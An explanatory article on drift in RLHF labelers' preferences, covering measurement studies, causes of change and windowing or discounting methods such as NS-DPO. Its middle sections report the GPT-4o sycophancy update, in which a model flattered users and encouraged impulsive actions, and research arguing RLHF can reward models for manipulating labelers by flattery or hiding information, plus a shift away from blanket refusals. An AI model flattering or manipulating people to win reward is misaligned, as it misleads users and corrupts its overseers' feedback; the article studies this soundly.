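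The last group is the main evidence of shifting weights, though part of the shift may be an artifact. Each session provides only 60 answers for estimating eight weights, so inconsistent answers make the estimates vary between sessions even if the person's criteria are fixed. The study's measure of weight change also adds up the changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only increase.

Prediction errors give a better test. The researchers trained a model on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Noise alone could explain this gap, because inconsistent answers are hard to predict at any time. Drift should make a model worse as it ages, so the researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In the least stable group, errors rose significantly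 with the number of comparisons since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The increase was small: the study's regression put it at less than two percentage points each time the number of comparisons doubled. Some people's weights seem to have drifted within days, but noise was probably a larger source of error.

The study doesn't report how much of the instability came from each source, because its stability score combines repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions. Its design would allow a comparison of the two kinds of repeats, since every repeated pair appeared twice per session.

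Asking people about their criteria is not a reliable substitute for measuring them. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced their answers. Those who answered most consistently had relied on few facts but reported that more had influenced them.

### Shifting scores in judgments about research ideas

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, with a median gap of 23 days. Each wave had six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper close to the participant's field. The published idea was the control, so it stayed the same in both waves, and participants didn't know it would reappear. They scored every idea from 0 to 10 for overall quality and rated it on eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity.

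The control's test-retest reliability was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.76. A value of 1 would mean that everyone gave the control the same score twice. With this much noise, one person's score has to move by about 4.4 points, nearly half the scale, before the change is convincing.

Averages are more precise. The control's mean score rose by 0.44 points, with an interval of −0.12 to 1.01, so the true change could be zero. Given how much the individual changes varied, a study would need about 200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size.

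Zhang and colleagues then tested whether participants had changed the importance they gave each dimension. They predicted overall quality from the eight dimension ratings and allowed the weights to differ between waves. None of the weights changed significantly.

The two waves also served as a test of an AI system. After the first wave, the team tuned an AI evaluator to match the ratings and used it to choose each participant's ideas for the second wave from the same pool of 100. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, which would normally count as an improvement. But the control had gone up too, and nobody had improved it. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each person's change on the control:

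corrected gain = change in score for AI ideas − change in score for the control

The result was −0.16, with an interval of −0.77 to 0.45. Economists use the same calculation, called difference-in-differences, to separate a policy's effect from a general trend. Nearly half of the AI ideas had appeared in both waves, so the team repeated the analysis without those ideas. A raw gain of 0.57 shrank to 0.12, which was not significant either.

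Zhang and colleagues say the gain disappeared, but the interval around the corrected figure still contains the original 0.29, so the evaluator may have helped. That interval also includes zero, as does the interval for the control's rise. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the gain was unreliable than that scientists had become more generous.

The correction assumes that people's standards shift by the same amount for the control and the AI ideas, and that the control measures this shift well. Neither assumption is certain, because the control scored much higher than the AI ideas and there was only one control per person. In a separate group of 24 people who rated all seven ideas twice, scores rose by an average of only 0.13, with an interval of −0.24 to 0.51. If that were the true drift, about 0.16 of the original gain would remain. Using several controls per person would make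 the correction less noisy but the survey longer.

### Why leniency matters for ratings but not for comparisons

In the kidney study, some people's weights shifted, while the scientists' weights looked stable and their leniency may have changed. These results are compatible because each study could miss a kind of change that the other could detect. The kidney study used comparisons, which can't reveal leniency. Zhang and colleagues estimated average weights for the whole group, so one scientist's growing interest in originality could cancel another's declining interest. The scientists also had a more familiar task, since they rated ideas in their own field, and most people have never had to choose between kidney patients.

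A labeler who becomes uniformly more lenient raises every rating by the same amount. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the increase cancels out and old comparisons don't go stale. The same change distorts a reward model trained directly on ratings from different dates. The antithesis study relies on similar reasoning. Its items appeared in random order, so a change in a labeler's overall standard would affect every group of papers about equally, and differences between groups would be more reliable than absolute rates.

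A change in a labeler's leniency cancels out of a comparison only if the labeler judges both outputs at the same time and the change affects all outputs equally. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a labeler gives A 6 points in January and B 6.4 points in June after becoming more generous. A developer who turns the two ratings into a comparison would record a win for B. If labelers become more forgiving only of incautious answers, caution counts for less in their judgments, and old comparisons can go stale.

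### Labels that may express no preference

A developer can measure a change in labelers' criteria only if the labelers had criteria before. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labelers may not have any. In one survey they cite, from 1964, people asked the same political questions months apart often gave answers that looked random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

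The team looked for non-attitudes in AI training data using PRISM, a data set in which people rate chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes. For example, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% appeared to be preferences made up on the spot. For example, one person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model as 87 one time and 54 another. The 57% does not apply to preference data in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings and sorted them by their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

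Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers may not average out, even in a large data set, because they can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of labelers gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

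The filtered verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings may partly cause the apparent consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Filtering could also remove labelers who changed their minds for good reasons, such as learning something from the work.

If a developer starts removing inconsistent labelers halfway through data collection, the majority's verdicts may shift even though no one's criteria have changed. The developer should therefore apply the same filter to both periods before comparing them. Anchors also need the same wording every time, because phrasing can affect ratings. In PluriHarms, when two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

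## Finding the cause of a change and deciding whether to follow it

Once anchor items show that labelers' criteria have changed, a developer has to find out why, because the same fall in output A's win rate can require opposite responses depending on its cause. The new verdicts are probably better than the old ones if labelers have learned something about painkillers, but probably worse if they are exhausted. The labels look the same in both cases, so the developer also has to check when the change began, whom it affected and which pairs it reversed.

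### New instructions

Developers revise the instructions they give labelers about what to reward. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, "since this is what we really care about". Doing the same during training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

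Under the final instructions, labelers were usually supposed to prefer the more truthful and harmless output. They were to choose the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. In the headache example, a labeler would choose A, which names a dose, under the training instructions, but B, which suggests asking a pharmacist, under the final ones. For an advertising slogan, the labeler would choose a much more helpful and slightly less accurate output under both.

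Partway through, the team also stopped asking labelers whether outputs were "potentially harmful", because answering took too much guesswork about how people would use the outputs. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Harmfulness labels from before and after that switch measure different things, even if nobody's values changed.

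New instructions change the verdicts of nearly all labelers suddenly, on a known date, and mostly on pairs that the new wording covers. To confirm the cause, a developer can give half of a group of new hires the old instructions and the other half the new ones, and have both halves judge the same anchors in the same week. If each half reproduces the verdicts that labelers gave when its instructions were in use, the instructions explain the change. Returning labelers are less suitable because they can't easily forget the version they have been using.

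A company may also change its rules after years of training on the old ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a deliberate change of this kind at OpenAI. Earlier models learned to judge the request and refuse outright if it seemed to seek instructions for wrongdoing, so their behavior depended on wording. For example, o3 gave full technical details when a neutrally worded prompt asked how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when a blunter prompt asked for the same information.

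For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe completions", which shift the judgment from the request to the output. The new test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so the model may give a general overview where it once had to refuse. In training, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and another for safety (s), and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

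Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and full technical details score 1 and 0. Under the new rules, their rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0. Labelers preferred the refusal to the overview under the old rules, so comparisons with that result are now stale. Comparisons that favor the refusal over the full details remain valid. Old comparisons that favor refusing users who say they want to hurt someone also remain valid, because the new rules still require the model to decline.

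With the product, the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety also varies from answer to answer. For an answer with helpfulness h and safety s, a small gain in safety raises the product h/s times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. That ratio is 1 for an answer scoring 0.9 on both, but only one third for an answer scoring 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.9 on safety. A weighted sum uses the same ratio for every answer, so it could not reproduce these tradeoffs even if the developer updated its weights.

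OpenAI trained two models that differed only in the safety method, and three to five outside reviewers compared their answers to each prompt without seeing the company's rules. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. The new rules seem closer to what people want, but the reviewers may have preferred such answers all along, so the result is not evidence that people's criteria had changed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar move away from bare refusals across safety research, which suggests that other developers also hold stale comparisons from when refusals were standard.

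### Learning by judging

Labelers may discover what they want only by looking at outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals using a tool that helps people write automatic checks for language model outputs. A model extracted names from 100 tweets, and participants marked outputs as good or bad. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of errors they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first failed any output that contained anything other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they accepted those in which most items were proper nouns.

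Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging outputs. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts in nutrition and math teaching, ordinary users, and language models to write criteria twice, first from the prompt alone and then after reading outputs. The criteria drifted between rounds, and in the second round all three groups wrote criteria about features that the outputs already contained. Reading outputs can therefore teach people what matters, but it can also narrow their attention to what a model happens to produce.

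Labelers sometimes change their criteria because they learn a fact. In the *FARPLS* study (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people compared videos of a robot arm picking up cans. One of them first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because it probably couldn't grab a fallen can. He then saw a robot pick up a fallen can, and changed the priority he gave to avoiding collisions. His earlier labels were based on a false belief, so a developer has no reason to keep them.

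These studies interviewed and observed 9 and 12 people, so they show that criteria can change in this way but not how often. Part of the effect would also disappear if people compared outputs side by side. The two participants who relaxed the proper noun rule would presumably still prefer an output with only proper nouns to one with a few mistakes.

If learning caused the change, its timing depends on how much each labeler has judged, so labelers who started in April will go through it about three months after those who started in January. New instructions would have changed both groups on the same day. Labelers who have learned something should also be able to say what it was, and should stand by the new verdict when they see it beside the old one.

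A developer can fix this by having labelers rejudge their earliest items. Starting labelers on a wide range of pairs also reduces the problem. Lyu and colleagues' labeling system does this so that people can form their criteria before they face subtle choices. Leaving these warm-up labels out of the training data would be safer still.

Pressure to be consistent can hide what labelers have learned. One of Shankar's participants twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades. The robot-labeling system repeats an old pair about once every ten rounds and shows labelers who answer differently a message that begins "Feeling tired?" The message may help labelers who are tired, but the man who learned that robots can pick up fallen cans could have received it for correcting himself. If a developer wants anchors to reveal changes in criteria, labelers need to know that they are allowed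 to disagree with their earlier answers.

### A new source of feedback

The criteria behind a reward can change even if every labeler judges as before. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished.

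OpenAI's ChatGPT update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. The new mix of feedback sources could have had this effect even if no labeler's criteria changed.

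A small example shows how this works. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a share m of the total weight, then

lead of the candid answer = (1 − m) × 1 − m × 2 = 1 − 3m

The candid answer gets the higher reward until the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. After that, the flattering answer does, even though each source gives the same scores as before.

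A change in the mix of sources shows up as win rates that hold steady within each source and shift only in the total. A developer who fits the criteria separately for each source will find no drift in any of them. The right response is to correct the weights of the sources. Giving less weight to old labels could make matters worse, because they come mostly from the source that had been preventing the problem.

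OpenAI presents this explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the company has also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases. The thumbs signal may therefore have caused only part of the shift.

The checks before release did not prevent the sycophancy. Results from the behavior tests were generally good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it partly measured the same kind of feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If a reward signal favors flattery, a test based on similar feedback will tend to favor it too.

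### Fatigue and distress

Labelers' judgments may also depend on the state they are in. Some of Lyu's participants became bored and mentally exhausted, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". Carelessness alone doesn't change how labelers weigh one quality against another, but strain might also change what they reward.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that labelers under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that acknowledge emotion immediately, offer unconditional validation and are slow to suggest practical steps. If so, the preference should be strongest on prompts about subjects such as grief, abuse or loneliness, and nearly absent on neutral questions.

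Such an effect would not average out in a large data set. If a fraction f of comparisons comes from labelers under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the pooled win rate for that kind of answer rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, it rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. A reward model fitted to these data would score that kind of answer 0.12 higher than the alternative.

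Training can enlarge the difference. For the ideal policy under the usual KL penalty with weight β, a shift of 0.12 in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(0.12/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3, which moves the favored answer's share of the two from 50% to 77%. If β is 1, its share rises only to 53%. The paper's values of f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in preference data.

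Shared working conditions also weaken the statistical tests for drift. Suppose 1,000 labelers work in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of teammates. They provide only about as much information as 48 independent labelers. The coin-toss test in the previous section reverses each labeler's flips separately, but here it should reverse a whole team's flips together. Five teams allow only 32 combinations of heads and tails, so the smallest possible p-value for a change in either direction is 2/32, or about 0.06. With five teams, the test therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the teams are.

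The indirect evidence comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see disturbing material under heavy workloads and with little support. Much less is known about people who compare model outputs. The paper describes a planned pilot study that would measure the style of the answers that three versions of one model give to 200 prompts. The pilot could show whether the measures work, but not that labelers' state caused any difference. A direct test would need records of labelers' working conditions, which public data sets usually lack.

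These records should make fatigue fairly easy to recognize. Its effects should grow within a session or after recent exposure to distressing prompts, and fade after a break. They should also persist when the developer compares only prompts on the same topic, judged under the same instructions.

To check whether fatigue changed the labels, a developer can have rested labelers rejudge a sample of late-session pairs and, if the verdicts differ, use the rested labelers' verdicts. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same tired people would not reveal the effect of fatigue. Replacing people with AI judges may not remove it, because a judge model trained on the affected comparisons could reproduce the same preference.

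### Influence by the model

Reading a model's outputs may affect the judgment of the labelers who are helping to train it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that RLHF can reward a model for persuading labelers by any available means, such as flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

An answer can win a comparison this way without changing anyone's criteria. Labelers may choose an answer that conceals a mistake while valuing accuracy as much as ever. Their criteria change only if the experience carries over to other judgments, for example if months of reading confident answers make them less tolerant of caution. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing preference data in which answers that matched a user's views were more likely to win. That supports the idea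 that people reward agreement, but it doesn't show that exposure to a model made them favor agreement more.

Carroll and colleagues' reasoning also suggests that the risk depends on how long an interaction training rewards. When training rewards single answers, a model doesn't earn more reward by changing how people will judge later ones. If whole conversations are rewarded, the model can learn strategies that work only over many turns. Repeated rounds of labeling may create a weaker form of the same problem, because labelers influenced in one round supply the reward for the next.

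A randomized trial could detect whether the current model's outputs have a lasting influence on labelers' criteria. One group of labelers judges those outputs for several weeks while another group judges older outputs, and both judge the same anchors before and after. If only the first group's judgments of the anchors change, the new outputs are responsible. The outputs may still have taught those labelers something true, so the developer should also give the labelers the relevant facts from an independent source. If their new preference disappears once they know what the outputs left out, it is a poor basis for training.

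### Which period's criteria should count

Knowing the cause of a change does not determine which criteria the policy should follow. The obvious candidates are the latest criteria, the earliest ones, and the ones labelers would endorse after careful thought. Carroll and colleagues compare such choices using a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, which extends the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning.

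In the standard model, an AI system takes an action in some state of the world, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The dynamic version adds the person's state of mind, θ, which covers everything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world:

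probability of the next step = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the action, and primes mark values one step later. The same action can receive different scores depending on which θ is used to score it. If no policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the model alone does not determine which policy is right.

In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. After the first exposure, he becomes a believer and always wants more. Bob judges the first exposure by his original preferences and scores it −100, but he scores every later one +100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him.

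Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives. These six are the most useful for thinking about old and new comparisons:

| Objective | Whose criteria score each action | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Converting Bob pays off from the third exposure |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Bob's original objection doesn't count at all, so converting him pays off at once |
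| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The person can't effectively change their mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held at each point without the AI system | Improvements that the system itself brings about don't count |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them: each must rate the policy at least as good as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

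Using the initial reward can lead a system to change people, even though it seems safe because later changes in the person can't raise the score. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that follows his initial criteria pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he scores every step at −10.

Regular retraining may not correct for a model's influence on people's preferences. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when a developer asks what he wants, he asks for more of them, and he gives the same answer at every later survey. Labelers whose criteria the model has changed would likewise apply those changed criteria to new comparisons. Labelers who have not seen the model's outputs can help developers estimate how criteria would have developed without it.

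These examples are deliberately simple, with invented scores. Carroll and colleagues use them to prove that each objective can fail and make no claim about how often that happens in practice. They also assume that the reward functions are known and that the system has a well-defined option of doing nothing. A developer would have to estimate the reward functions from data. But choosing the target would be a problem even if those functions were known, so better measurement alone cannot solve it.

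### Letting the cause decide

The best argument for following later criteria is that people correct their own mistakes, and a developer who kept to the earliest criteria would preserve those mistakes. The man in the robot study knew more at the end than at the beginning. OpenAI gave a similar reason for replacing outright refusals, which it considered suitable for early models but too crude for newer ones that can reason about what is safe to say.

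Later criteria can also be worse. Labelers may be tired, or a model may have persuaded them to change their criteria. Always following the latest data would treat these changes as improvements and reward a model for causing them.

One reasonable approach is to follow changes that come from better information or a legitimate decision, and to resist those that come from strain or manipulation. Carroll and colleagues offer some support for considering more than the scores. They point out that the influence in Bob's case can seem desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. If the system gave Bob music lessons that he disliked until he learned to enjoy them, the scores could be the same as in the original case, yet many people would approve.

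The rule requires somebody to decide which causes are legitimate, and a company may be tempted to describe any change that makes its product more popular as learning. This is harder to do if the company writes down how it will treat each cause before it knows how the criteria have changed. When the cause is new instructions, following the change means following the developer rather than the labelers. That is straightforward when the developer has only clarified what it wanted, as with InstructGPT's final evaluations, but more contentious when users would object to the new rules.

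A change can have more than one cause. Suppose A's win rate falls from 62% to 27%, but is 40% among comparable labelers who have just had a day off. Fatigue would then account for 13 of the 35 points. The remaining 22 points need another explanation, and the developer should treat 40% rather than 27% as the current preference until they find one.

Labelers' considered criteria are attractive in such cases. To find them, the developer gives rested labelers the relevant facts, shows them the old and new verdicts without saying which is which, and asks for a final decision with reasons. This is a privileged reward in the table's terms, and it involves the same kind of choice. The developer selects the facts and the people, and a biased selection could steer the answer. The process is also slow, so it suits a few hundred important tradeoff pairs better than a whole data set.

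Sometimes the developer won't find a cause, as with the kidney study's participants whose weights shifted within days. The developer can still act where both sets of criteria agree. In the headache example, output C is as helpful as A and more cautious, so the developer can train the policy toward C without deciding which exchange rate is right. But if the only options are A and B and the two rates favor different ones, the developer has to leave the policy as it is or choose one of the rates. ParetoUD uses the same idea and has the same limitation.

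A developer should check the causes in the table from the top down, because existing records are enough to check the first two, while checking the last requires an experiment.

| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New source of feedback | Win rates are steady within each source and change only in the total | Correct the weights of the sources and keep the old comparisons |
| New instructions | Nearly all labelers change on the same date, mainly on pairs the new wording covers | Follow the new version if the decision was deliberate and legitimate, and relabel the pairs it affects |
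| Learning by judging | The change follows the number of items each labeler has judged, and labelers can explain it | Follow it, and have labelers rejudge their earliest items |
| Fatigue or distress | The change grows within sessions or after distressing prompts, and fades with rest | Don't follow it; use verdicts from rested labelers and improve working conditions |
| Influence by the model | Only labelers who saw the new outputs change, and independent facts reverse the change | Don't follow it; use labelers who haven't seen those outputs |
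| No cause found | The change persists after all these checks | Act where old and new criteria agree, and ask for considered verdicts on the rest |

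## Choosing a fixed window or discount for older data

The simplest way to follow a change in criteria is to give older comparisons less influence. A developer can use a window, which keeps only the most recent comparisons, or a discount, which keeps all of them but multiplies each one's weight by a discount factor γ, below 1, for every time step of age. Both rules use age as a rough sign of staleness, and both require someone to choose the window length or γ in advance.

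### How long a window should be

Suppose labelers judge m pairs of one kind each week, and the developer wants to know how often current labelers choose output A. The developer estimates this by averaging the labels from the last w weeks.

A longer window reduces noise. If a single label has variance s², the average of mw labels has variance s²/(mw). But a longer window also increases the lag. If A's win rate moves by δ every week in the same direction, the labels are w/2 weeks old on average, so their average trails the present rate by δw/2. Adding the variance to the square of the lag gives

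squared error = s²/(mw) + (δw/2)²

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the error is smallest at

w = (2s²/(mδ²))^(1/3)

If a win for A counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of a label is at most 0.25. With a variance of 0.25, 100 labels a week, and a drift of one percentage point a week (δ = 0.01), the best window is 3.7 weeks. At that drift, A's win rate in the headache example would take 35 weeks to fall from 62% to 27%. If the drift is ten times slower (δ = 0.001), the best window is 17 weeks.

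The square root of the squared error gives the typical error in percentage points:

| Drift | 3.7-week window | 17-week window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a week | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 points a week | 2.6 | 1.5 |

A window that is too long does more damage here than one that is too short, because the lag grows in proportion to the window's length, while the noise shrinks only with the square root of that length.

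A developer can estimate δ from anchor items. In the earlier example, labels on 400 repeated tradeoff pairs shifted 8 points toward caution between January and June, or about 0.36 points a week. With 100 labels a week, the formula gives a window of about 7 weeks. The 95% interval for that shift was 3.5 to 12.5 points, which corresponds to windows of 13 to 5 weeks.

The number m should include only labels relevant to the question. If only 15 of the 100 weekly labels concern tradeoff pairs, the best window for those pairs rises from 3.7 to 6.9 weeks at a drift of one point a week. A single window for the whole data set therefore tends to be too short for rare kinds of pairs or too long for common ones.

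Theorists split the error in the same way without assuming steady drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) shows that the error of an estimate from the latest r samples is at most a statistical error, which falls as r grows, plus a drift error, which depends on how far the present differs from earlier times in the window. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) uses the same split. The best window depends on the pattern of the drift as well as its speed. If A's win rate rose or fell by a point at random each week, the changes would partly cancel, and the best window would be about 9 weeks instead of 3.7.

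The formula doesn't help with a sudden change. After a large one, the best window starts at the change point, so it gets longer every week. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves a related result, that no fixed window length lets a standard windowed algorithm achieve the best possible long-run performance across all problems with at most one change. This is because short windows keep discarding useful data and long ones can retain misleading data. Some methods avoid this problem by adjusting the window as data arrive.

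### Windows, discounts and restarts

A discount gradually reduces the weight of older data. If γ = 0.95, a comparison 50 steps old keeps 0.95^50, or about 0.08, of its original weight. The weight halves every 13.5 steps. *Discrete-event Tensor Factorization* (2025), which is about recommender systems, specifies the discount by its half-life, and developers may find that easier to picture than γ.

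Unequal weights make a data set less informative than its size suggests. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For a long history with the same number of comparisons at every step, this is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) steps' worth of data. With γ = 0.95, that is 39 steps, however much longer the history gets.

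The weighted average age of the data is γ/(1 − γ), or 19 steps. A window of 39 steps contains data aged 0 to 38 steps, so its average age is also 19. The ages match in this way for every γ, so under steady drift, a discount and a window of the same effective size have exactly the same noise and lag. The window formula therefore also works for setting a discount. For example, a window of 3.7 weeks is about 26 days, which corresponds to γ = 25/27, or 0.926 a day.

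After a sudden change in criteria, discounting reduces the weight of old labels faster at first, but a fixed window eventually removes them completely. Ten steps after the change, old labels still have 60% of the total weight with γ = 0.95 and 74% in the 39-step window. After 31 steps, the share is about 20% for both. After 39 steps, the window contains no old labels, while the discount still gives them 14% of the weight.

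A restart discards all earlier data at once, either on a regular schedule or at a chosen moment. Suppose labelers compare A with B ten times at each of 100 steps, and their weights change suddenly after step 90, so that A's true win rate falls from 62% to 27%. The rules then give these estimates of the present rate:

| Rule | Weight on old labels | Estimated win rate of A | Effective sample size |
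|---|---|---|---|
| Count all data equally | 90% | 59% | 1,000 |
| Window of 39 steps | 74% | 53% | 390 |
| Discount, γ = 0.95 | 60% | 48% | 385 |
| Discount, γ = 0.8 | 11% | 31% | 90 |
| Restart after step 90 | 0% | 27% | 100 |

The restart is better than γ = 0.8 because it removes the bias and leaves slightly more usable data. It is the natural choice when the developer knows the date of a large change, such as when labelers receive new instructions. But a badly timed restart can leave too little data. If the developer restarted after step 98, only 20 comparisons would remain, and the standard error would be about 10 points.

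Scheduled restarts work less well when labelers' criteria drift gradually, because the data are most outdated just before each restart and there are hardly any just after it.

Researchers have compared these rules mostly on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picks. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always picking the option that is best at the time.

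In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008), Garivier and Moulines proved similar regret bounds for windows and discounts under sudden changes, with a slight advantage for windows. In one of their simulations, one option's success rate jumped from 40% to 90% in round 3,000 and fell back in round 5,000, while the best alternative stayed at 50%. An algorithm that averaged all past rewards took a very long time to return to the 50% option after the fall. The algorithms with a window or a discount recovered much faster and did about equally well. They were also nearly equal in a second simulation, where one option's success rate rose and fell smoothly. Garivier and Moulines set the window length and discount rate using the number of sudden changes, which a developer wouldn't normally know.

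For gradual drift, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, note that windows, discounts and restarts all have regret bounds that grow at the same rate if the user knows the total drift in advance. In their simulation, the true weights turned slowly through a full circle over 6,000 rounds, and neither scheduled restarts nor restarts triggered by a change detector beat discounting. The settings may explain part of the scheduled restarts' disadvantage. By their formulas, the discount had an effective sample of about 86 rounds, while the scheduled restarts never had more than about 34 rounds of data.

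Some systems combine a discount with a minimum weight. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses such a floor in a model of people who are still adapting their movements, so that old observations never lose all influence. For preference data, a floor would preserve some information about rare kinds of pairs, but in a large archive it could let old labels outweigh new ones again. With γ = 0.95, the discounted weights add up to the equivalent of 20 steps of fresh data, and a floor of 0.05 on 1,000 older steps would add the equivalent of 50 more.

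### Adding a discount to DPO

Son and colleagues applied discounting to language models in a method called non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO). It starts from a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the reward depends on the time t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = sigmoid(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

Statisticians already had models of this kind. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025), for example, uses one to rank items whose scores change over time.

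Estimating a separate reward for every time step would take a great deal of data. NS-DPO estimates only the present reward, at time T, from comparisons that labelers made at steps 1 to T − 1. Its loss is

loss = sum of −γ^(T − t − 1) × log sigmoid(r(winner, T) − r(loser, T))

Comparisons from the latest step, T − 1, have a weight of 1, and earlier ones have less. The formula treats an old label as a current label with less weight, without reconstructing what labelers wanted in the past. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary loss, where age makes no difference.

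As in standard DPO, β log(π/π_ref) takes the place of the reward, so the developer can train the policy directly. For one comparison, training moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β × γ^(T − t − 1) × sigmoid(−h) × (gradient of log π(winner) − gradient of log π(loser))

Here h is the policy's implied reward for the preferred response minus its implied reward for the rejected one. As in standard DPO, the factor sigmoid(−h) makes the update larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. NS-DPO adds only the power of γ, so it takes no more computation than standard DPO.

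Suppose γ = 0.95. For a fresh comparison that the policy ranks correctly by two points, the two factors multiply to 1 × 0.12 = 0.12. For a comparison 50 steps older that the policy ranks wrongly by one point, they multiply to 0.08 × 0.73, or about 0.06. The fresh comparison has about twice as much influence, even though the policy has less to learn from it.

The sigmoid factor partly counteracts the discount. As the policy learns present preferences, its rankings diverge from stale comparisons, which raises their sigmoid factor. But that factor can never exceed 1, so it can't keep offsetting a power of γ that shrinks with age.

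### What the theoretical guarantee requires

Son and colleagues also proved a limit on NS-DPO's regret, which here means the expected reward of the best policy for present criteria minus that of the trained policy. The proof allows criteria to change suddenly or gradually, as long as the total change stays within a variation budget B:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

The vector θ_t contains the parameters of the best policy at step t, and the double bars denote the length of each change. If the parameters were the weights in the headache example, the change from (1, 0.5) to (1, 2) would use 1.5 units of the budget, whether it took a day or a year. If the weights later changed back, the total would be 3 units, even though the criteria would end where they began.

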